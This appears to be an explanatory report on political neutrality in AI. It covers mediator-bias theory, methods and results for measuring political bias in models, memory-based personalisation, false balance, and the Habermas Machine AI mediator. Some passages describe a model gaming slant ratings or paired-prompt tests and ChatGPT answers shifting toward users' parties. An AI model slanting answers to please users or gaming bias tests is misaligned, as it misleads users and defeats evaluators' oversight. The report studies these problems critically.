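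Kamijo and colleagues interpret this as a dilemma for experts, because people take revised advice as a sign of ignorance and consistent advice as a sign of bias. A developer faces the same problem when new evidence requires a model to change its answer about, say, a vaccine. Encouragingly, guessers followed an automated adviser more readily than a human one, and the dilemma was milder with the automated adviser. Guessers who could draw their own balls also rejected some wrong advice and guessed correctly at least as often as the others. But guessing about coloured balls doesn't involve party loyalty, and no participant had heard a politician call the automated adviser biased.

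### When a biased source is easier to believe

Some political scientists argue that a mediator with a known bias can be more credible than a neutral one. Kydd (2002) makes this case in *Which Side Are You On?* with a model of two states in a territorial dispute. One state holds the territory and must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its rival would go to war. A mediator has some private information about this. If she warns that the rival will fight and the holder believes her, the holder concedes more and war becomes less likely.

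A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a reason to warn the holder of a territory that its rival will fight, even when this is false, so the holder has no reason to believe her. A mediator who is somewhat on the holder's side wants it to keep as much territory as it safely can. She would tell the holder if the rival was bluffing, so the holder can believe her when she advises a concession. But a mediator who wanted the territory kept even more than the holder did would urge it to stand firm whatever the evidence, so too much bias would also make her advice unreliable.

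Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, correctly warned Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, but they did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo, at a time when Russian officials believed NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so Milosevic could take its warning seriously.

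These cases support the theory less than they seem to. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, so his failure shows the weakness of a mediator who favors the other side but is little evidence about neutral ones. Milosevic gave in after almost three months of bombing. Kydd also cites a statistical study of international crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied with the mediator, which fits the idea that mediators restrain their own friends.

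Kydd's unbiased mediator wants peace and has no particular attachment to the truth. An AI that a developer has tuned to produce agreement is similar, since each camp could reasonably suspect it of exaggerating the other's determination in order to get a deal. Kydd's argument is much weaker against an AI tuned for accuracy, although the camps would need some way of knowing which kind they had. Kydd accepts that an unbiased expert might be credible when both sides are only unsure how an agreement would work out in practice. Summarising evidence on a policy is closer to this than to reporting whether an enemy is bluffing.

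A reputation for honesty could also make a neutral mediator believable, but Kydd points out that such a reputation is hard to build, because when a state makes a concession and avoids war, nobody finds out whether its rival would have fought. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to expose their deceptions. Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), further limits the case for bias. It considers a mediator who tries to persuade two parties to trust each other. To succeed in a single encounter, the mediator has to care about the issue and hold a moderate position on it. A mediator who is biased towards one side will fail, and so will one who cares only about cooperation. An openly partisan AI might therefore help persuade its own camp to compromise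 but be unable to convince two camps of each other's good faith.

Calvert (1985) gave another reason to value biased advisers, showing that a rational decision maker with imperfect advice should sometimes seek out sources that lean towards what they already favour, even if those sources are no easier to consult. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a strong warning. For example, a minister's enthusiastic adviser might approve 95% of good projects and 60% of bad ones. When this adviser says no, the odds that the project is bad rise eightfold, because the adviser rejects 40% of bad projects and 5% of good ones. A neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time would raise the odds only fourfold. But the enthusiast's approval, which the minister will hear most of the time,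 is weak evidence that a project is good.

Later theory suggests that a moderate amount of disagreement is best. Che and Kartik (2007) find in *Opinions as Incentives* that advisers work harder to gather information but disclose less of it when their opinions differ more from the decision maker's, and that the decision maker still benefits from some difference. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that a leader may even drop a loyal adviser to keep a better-informed but more biased one truthful, as long as the bias is not too large.

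A concession by an AI model with a known lean could persuade people whom a neutral model would not. If a model that usually sides with progressives accepts a conservative argument about rents, progressives have more reason to take that argument seriously. People may also be more tolerant of sources that don't pretend to be neutral. A Washington Post article on the hostile media effect reports that openly biased news sources usually draw fewer charges of bias than ones that explore both sides. That could be because their opponents never read them, so experiments with openly partisan chatbots are a better test. A concession is also only informative if the model's lean is real and stable. A model that is only acting out a partisan role might concede points more or less at random.

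Some successful mediators are neither neutral nor outsiders. Wehr and Lederach (1991) call a mediator with close connections to the conflict an "insider-partial". *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such mediators can sometimes be effective, and suggests that researchers could look for an AI that both camps trust even though it openly takes a side. It isn't obvious that an AI could fill this role, because it doesn't have to live among the people it advised if its advice turns out to be wrong. A village priest or a union official who mediates a local dispute knows the people involved and has to live among them afterwards, which gives everyone a reason to expect fair treatment.

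## How is political neutrality in AI defined and measured?

AI companies tune their models against various tests of political neutrality, partly because in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. But *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. There are five main kinds of measure, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

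| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | Political quiz or survey questions for the model | A position on a political map |
| Readers' judgements | The model's answers, with people from each party as raters | An average slant, from left to right |
| Developers' tests | Opposing or emotionally charged requests, usually with another AI as rater | A score for even-handedness or bias |
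| Coverage | An answer and the range of views people hold | The share of those views that the answer includes |
| Maximum equal approval | Several answers, with people on each side of the issue as raters | The answer both sides approve of most highly and most equally |

Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 conference paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Stray and colleagues, who cite that paper, explain that if neutrality meant never changing anyone's political views, a neutral AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. If one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. An AI can also avoid taking a view by refusing to answer, but that is little help to a citizens' assembly that needs a briefing.

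### Political quizzes

The easiest method is to give the model a political quiz and score it as if it were a person. The Political Compass, a popular choice, is an online test that asks people to agree or disagree with propositions. It plots the result on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Models often score some way from the centre.

Stray and colleagues point out that the centre of such a map is not necessarily neutral. Its position depends on the propositions the test's writers chose, and a different set of questions about tax would move it. Matching average public opinion is not necessarily neutral either, because the majority view is itself a political position. Most of these tests are also multiple choice, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about immigration will usually get several paragraphs.

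A central score could mean that the model has no coherent politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis about the smallest models, whose answers may barely depend on the content of the propositions. Refusals cause a similar problem, since a model that declines to answer can look like a moderate. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, therefore measure avoidance separately from bias. Opposite leans can also cancel out when a test has only one axis. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude from their audit that testers need several axes.

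### Readers' judgements of slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant by asking ordinary readers to rate it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven.

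The answers probably did favour the left, and the Democrats' ratings are the stronger evidence for this. Democrats mostly saw a lean to the left, whereas the hostile media effect alone would have led committed Democrats to see even-handed answers as leaning to the right.

One question researchers put to AI models was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer favoring abolition because it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, a Google model's answer gave strong arguments from both sides and included the point that the states remain divided. Readers found answers like this less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them.

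Neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". A developer could probably improve a model's slant rating by teaching it to write like this, without changing which facts it presents. Hall accepts that such ratings don't measure whether an answer is correct.

Rankings of companies by perceived slant go out of date quickly. In May 2025, Harrison reported that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and that xAI's came second. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that by late summer, readers rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. Google's Gemini was the only one they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

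### Developers' own tests

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers mostly use AI graders instead. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses paired prompts. A tester asks a model for the same kind of help from two opposing positions, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The grader also notes whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and anyone can download and run it.

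In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests to write humorous political stories and to persuade the user. Scores are now so high that the test can hardly separate the best models.

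Readers judged Grok the most left-leaning major model, yet it scored 96% on paired prompts a few months later. The versions may have differed, but the two results are compatible even if they didn't, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one side when someone asks it directly whether to abolish the death penalty.

Paired prompts have a more serious problem when the evidence on a question favors one side. Honest answers will then favor that side too, and a model could earn a higher score by overstating the weaker case. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, but none of the test's three scores measures accuracy.

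OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, describes a test of about 500 prompts. Each of 100 topics has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 rates the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
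- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts increased it most. The test excludes answers that use web search, a large omission for anyone interested in current politics.

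OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so bias could be much more common in answers to political questions. For example, if one response in a thousand dealt with a politically slanted question, almost a tenth of those responses could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

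Meta has published less about its method. *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* quotes the company's claim that Llama 4 refuses political questions less often and is "dramatically more balanced" in which ones it refuses. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, more than any other model tested.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to any company grading its own models. He argues that a model with a political bias may be unable to detect it, that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product. The developers' best reply is that AI graders agree with each other more often than people do. Claude and GPT-5, which come from rival companies, agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85%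 of the time.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, though. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two answers is probably easier than placing an article on a scale, so these figures don't discredit paired prompts. But graders can apply different standards to paired prompts too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but failed to do what the user had asked. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

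### Coverage of the range of views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) assess how many views an answer includes. Their OvertonScore is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. Stray and colleagues describe the score as the proportion of perspectives within that window that appear in the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested the idea with 1,208 participants.

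Measuring coverage helps catch answers that leave out a whole camp, which matters for an AI that summarises a public consultation. But adding another perspective always improves the score, even if it makes the answer long and unreadable or annoys people whose views were already included. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the claims behind each view are true.

Journalists have used a simpler version of this idea. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports a Washington Post analysis that found ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. Such a test would miss the bias of a model that mentions both sides but always recommends the same one.

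### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, so they call an answer neutral if people with opposing views approve of it as highly and as equally as possible. This is similar to bridging, which ranks content by approval from people who usually disagree.

Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval from each side of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The point of maximum equal approval is the answer on this frontier with the smallest difference |s₁ − s₂|.

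The study applied this rule to each issue separately, but the averages over all 20 issues show how the rule works. "Default" means the model received minimal instructions. GPT also wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | On the frontier? |
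| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |

Grok's default answer is as even as the balanced one, but both sides like it less, so it is not on the frontier. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral, and so would many refusals. The one-sided answers are on the frontier because no other answer pleases their own side as much, but the second step rules them out.

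If the frontier is continuous and some answers favour each side, it contains exactly one point where the two sides approve equally. Comparing the scores by ratio, or maximising the approval of the less satisfied side, would lead to the same point. However, the researchers compared only eight answers to each prompt, so an answer better than their winner may well exist.

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided, including abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. They defined the two sides by answers to a standard survey question on each issue, so the "conservative side" means the people who gave the more conservative answer, whatever their party. This matters because opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main liberal–conservative divide. For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly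 charged in either direction. They collected eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, or 1,600 in total.

The 7,434 participants each read four answers, on different issues, without knowing which model wrote them. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced the 208,152 ratings in the public dataset, PARETO. Each answer had only about 19 readers, but each type of answer had about 186 on each issue, so the results for whole issues are much more reliable than those for any one answer.

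The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both on school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech. On average, all the default answers except Grok's were more popular with the liberal side. Grok's average was even, but its answers appealed much more to liberals on abortion and a universal basic income and much more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy, so the average would not reassure a political party that cares mostly about one of these issues.

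People liked an answer that took their own side slightly more than a balanced one, by less than 10% on average. But on abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer, and on cutting police funding, the liberal side's was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

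Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rate unslanted answers as much better. But readers in that study judged for themselves which answers were slanted, and people may not notice a slant they agree with. Stray and colleagues instructed GPT to write one-sided answers and found that people slightly preferred those on their own side, which complicates Hall's finding. Both studies suggest that a balanced model could still attract many users, except perhaps on the issues they care about most.

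A high approval score is not evidence that an answer is accurate. The researchers chose questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The balanced answers might do worse on a question where one camp is mistaken, but this experiment can't show how much worse.

Participants also gave similar ratings for trust, fairness, bias and approval, as if all the statements measured one general feeling about the answer. Earlier research on news credibility found the same for perceived accuracy and honesty, so asking people whether an answer is accurate would probably also measure their approval of it. Average fairness ratings were at most 2% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the reader's side, which means people thought the one-sided answer was at least as fair as the balanced one.

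Stray and colleagues still expect their standard to encourage accuracy, because people will object when the other side's arguments are misleading. They leave this question for future research. Their expectation seems plausible for errors that opponents can spot, but the standard does not protect against errors that both sides share or that neither can check.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

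Most of these tests use the same answers for everyone or assume the model has no information about the user. ChatGPT, however, has a memory that draws on a person's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers of how this memory affects political answers. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. They used a browser extension to ask ChatGPT about Senate candidates, the administration, voting advice and local election news through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

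Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers used memory. Because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, the baseline was the difference in slant between two answers to the same question without memory. The difference between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

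This effect is small, and the results are preliminary. The judges may have political leanings, but these should matter less here because the researchers compared answers to the same question from the same account. Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got answers rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on. A Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs got answers rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In the Republican's case, memory moved the answer towards the user's party and also made it look more neutral.

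Users would struggle to notice the slant. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In the other answers, the slant seemed to come from emphasis, while sources and tone hardly changed.

A shared source is useful because opponents can refer to the same text. If two neighbours from rival parties ask ChatGPT about tariffs and get answers with different emphases, each may think a neutral AI has confirmed their view, and neither can see what the other read. An auditor who tests the model through a fresh account won't see either answer.

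Personalisation could also raise a model's approval ratings while destroying the neutrality those ratings are supposed to protect. In the PARETO data, an AI that gave each side its own one-sided answer would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. Those scores are higher than the balanced answer's, and just as equal across the two sides. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the same set of answers at random to people on both sides, but a company that asked its users to rate their own conversations would not. For a public consultation, organisers should turn memory off and give everyone the same answer. Turning memory off may not be enough, because the model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location.

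### False balance

An old complaint about neutrality is that it treats unequal claims as equal. In 1949 the Fairness Doctrine began requiring American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. As Hall recounts in *AI's Political Architecture*, critics said that broadcasters avoided such issues for fear of having to give everyone airtime, and the government repealed the rule in 1987. AI systems have also treated unequal claims as equal. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

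Hall proposes that models present the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state the facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is extremely hard, and wants developers to publish how their models decide.

Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies mix facts and values, and that many factual disputes are about which sources to believe. They also think a view is no longer fringe once it has enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy. They argue that excluding those supporters could turn them against democracy, but would make exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. This is a reasonable argument for letting people hear their own position in a debate, but a weak one for being vague about whether a factual claim is true.

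Somebody still has to decide which positions count as sides. One method that Stray and colleagues suggest would include the position of any group that is large and like-minded enough. If there is room for k positions in a population of n people, a group needs n/k members, or 250 for four positions and 1,000 citizens. The rule does not test whether a group's beliefs are true, so if 300 of those citizens wrongly thought that road injuries had risen, their view would qualify.

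*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, adapts Wikipedia's neutrality rule into a definition for AI raters. Under this definition, a neutral article should present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", distinguish facts from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views. Proportional treatment avoids giving a handful of dissenters half the article, but the result depends heavily on whether the proportions reflect the views of experts or of voters. Using experts' views would protect better against popular mistakes, but a camp that distrusts those experts would be no more likely to accept the result.

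Some critics worry that equal treatment favours whoever is already powerful. Hall warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant. Stray and colleagues reply that their standard gives a small minority's approval the same weight as a large majority's, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The first reply only addresses the worry when the less powerful side is also the smaller one.

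When a question mixes facts and values, developers could test the two parts of the answer separately. If a model were asked whether the town in the earlier example should keep its streets closed to through traffic, it could state the fall in injuries as a fact and then give each party's argument about the delays. Readers from both parties would rate only the arguments, and an auditor would check the injury figure.

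## Can AI mediators find common ground fairly?

An AI mediator writes on behalf of the people who will read its text, so its fairness depends on whose opinions the text includes as well as how neutral it sounds. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

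### From five opinions to one statement

Members of a group never talk to each other directly. They work in private, as in mediation where the mediator meets each party separately before proposing a deal. A typical group has five people and a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" One round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
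3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several statements to show.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting method picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
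7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank these too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the predicting model on rankings by earlier participants. For each member, it gives every candidate a score. If statements A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the member prefers A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

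so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol disagree about the voting age, and the system has three drafts: lower it to 16 for all elections, lower it for local elections only, or keep it at 18. The model predicts that Ann would rank them in that order, Ben would rank them in the reverse order, and Carol would put local elections first, all elections second and 18 last. The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs.

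| Contest | Ann | Ben | Carol | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All elections or local only | All | Local | Local | Local wins 2–1 |
| Local only or stay at 18 | Local | 18 | Local | Local wins 2–1 |
| All elections or stay at 18 | All | 18 | All | All wins 2–1 |

Each person has a different favourite, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The statement on local elections wins because it beats both others.

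Sometimes no statement beats all the others. With seven people, A might beat B by 5–2, B might beat C by 5–2, and C might beat A by 4–3. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of only 4. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 5, while B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of 4, so A wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a single model writes all of them.

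If more than half the group ranks a statement first, the Schulze method always picks it, however much the others dislike it, so three members out of five can get their way at this step. The minority has to rely on the drafting, or on members of the majority who prefer an accommodating text. Maximum equal approval, by contrast, gives each side the same weight whatever its size. In their 2026 essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could give minorities more weight by choosing another rule. The team behind an earlier version of the system tried several rules, including one based only on the views of the most dissenting member.

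One wrong prediction can also change the result. If the model mistakenly predicted that Carol would put all elections first and local elections second, the statement on all elections would win both its contests. Tessler and colleagues warn that such mistakes may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Members later rank the statements themselves, but they see only the drafts that won the simulated elections.

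### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. The other members read one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

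The human mediators were fellow participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional. The experiment also had no critique round, whereas a good professional would presumably ask people what they meant and go back to anyone who felt left out. The system's more important advantage is probably speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

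The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that members agreed more strongly with the AI's statements.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, compared the statements with the original opinions. They found the AI's statements clearer, more logical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The last of these findings is the main evidence that people saw the AI as more impartial. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's opening summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages, presumably because of the finding about the writer's own opinion.

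In the standard procedure, participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. The main article doesn't say whether members of the human-mediator groups knew which of their two statements was the AI's. If they did, the label may have influenced some of them, which could have raised or lowered the 56%.

### Who moved, and in which direction

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on an issue by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main experiments, this score rose by about eight points on average. In the first, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

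Reading other people's opinions does not seem to be enough to produce this change. When 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, their groups were as divided afterwards as before. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so the effect may come from the procedure of writing a joint statement, whoever writes it. Participants reported no change in their own views after 60% of the rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group after 30%.

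Critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the AI ignored some of them. Members gave higher rankings to the statements that took account of the critiques.

The revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight. To measure this, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no". Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because they had more objections to the first version.

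This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. Where a person's text fell on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed. A statement can also fall at the right point between yes and no without including any of the minority's reasons. If Ben opposes letting 16-year-olds vote because he thinks teachers would influence their pupils, a lukewarm endorsement is closer to his position than a strong one, but it still leaves out his argument.

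Although the text gave the minority extra weight, opinions still tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This could be because the majority often had better arguments, or because people like to be on the winning side. The researchers tested whether people moved because they saw more statements favouring the majority, and found no such relationship.

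The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
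| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Four of these five shifts were towards positions that the British left usually holds, so a conservative might reasonably suspect that the AI steered people. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). But this test relies on differences between groups, so it would probably miss a lean that affected every group equally. The shifts might well have come from people spending an hour thinking about a topic such as prisons, but the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same nine questions without the AI, so it can't show whether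 they did.

### Misplaced faith in a machine

In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants may wrongly believe the Habermas Machine is objective. According to MINT Lab's summary of the letter, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, they argue that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. In a group of five, two outvoted members might accept a statement because they think the computer has found the group's common view, even though a rule that protected the least satisfied member would have chosen a different statement.

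This objection is about whether people's trust is well placed. Their preference for the AI's statements doesn't show that it is, because participants could have preferred those statements whether or not they understood the system. Researchers could test this directly by telling some groups that a human wrote the AI's statements and explaining the voting rule in detail to others.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* did vary the label, though on a different task. People discussed a health conspiracy theory with a language model that the researchers labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label rated their partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and as more of a threat to their freedom. We would expect the opposite if most people assumed machines were objective. But among those who saw the AI label, people with more faith in machines also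 thought the chatbot more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). Cohen and Kugelberg's concern may therefore apply to some people much more than to others, and a political camp with more people who have faith in machines would be easier to win over for bad reasons.

Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a language model generated the discussion questions and the designers then removed ones that might provoke offensive comments. In effect, an AI and its developer set the agenda before anyone wrote an opinion. Palomo Hernández also objects that the system overemphasises agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private.

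The objection about agreement is only partly convincing. As Tessler and colleagues explain, common ground can include a statement of what the group disagrees about, and people can accept such a statement without giving up their positions. A tool that showed a council exactly where its residents disagree would be useful. But the researchers tuned the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement, and people might endorse a vague, inoffensive statement more than a precise description of their disagreement.

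Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. This would help with accuracy and might also reduce misplaced faith, since Carol would see that the system had been guessing her views. It would help less with the voting rule, because few people are likely to study chains of pairwise wins before deciding whether a summary of their town's opinions is fair.

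### Summarising a thousand opinions

Members of a five-person group can compare the AI mediator's statement with what they wrote, but nobody will read a thousand opinions to check a summary. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a summary on this scale could include opinions that nobody expressed, and that a system rewarded for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The experiments showing that minorities got at least their proportional weight involved groups of up to five, so they are weak evidence that minorities would get that weight in a public consultation.

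One proposal is to build the summary in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could check the statement from their own table and follow what happened to it at the next stage.

Working in stages could also erase a minority's view. Suppose 30% of the residents oppose a plan and the organisers assign seats at random. Opponents would be a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table passed on only its majority's view, the next stage would receive about five statements against the plan, usually no more than one or two in any cluster. The final summary would then show almost no opposition, although 300 people had objected. To prevent this, organisers should require every table to report its disagreements too.

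Organisers can test a summariser before they use it. They could give it a set of opinions in which they know how many people hold each view and why, then check whether the summary gets the proportions right and includes the minority's reasons. They should repeat the test with the minority's opinions written in dialect or with poor spelling, because a system might do well only with fluent writers. Tessler and colleagues also suggest using a second AI to look for flaws, and cite an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find more mistakes in summaries.

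A summary can accurately reflect a group's views and still be false. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If four of a group's five members wrongly believe that road injuries rose after the town closed its streets to through traffic, "we are concerned about the rise in injuries" would accurately describe what most of them think. The fifth member might object in a critique, but the other four would still win the vote. Reading the hospital records to the group first would help more than any improvement to the voting rule.

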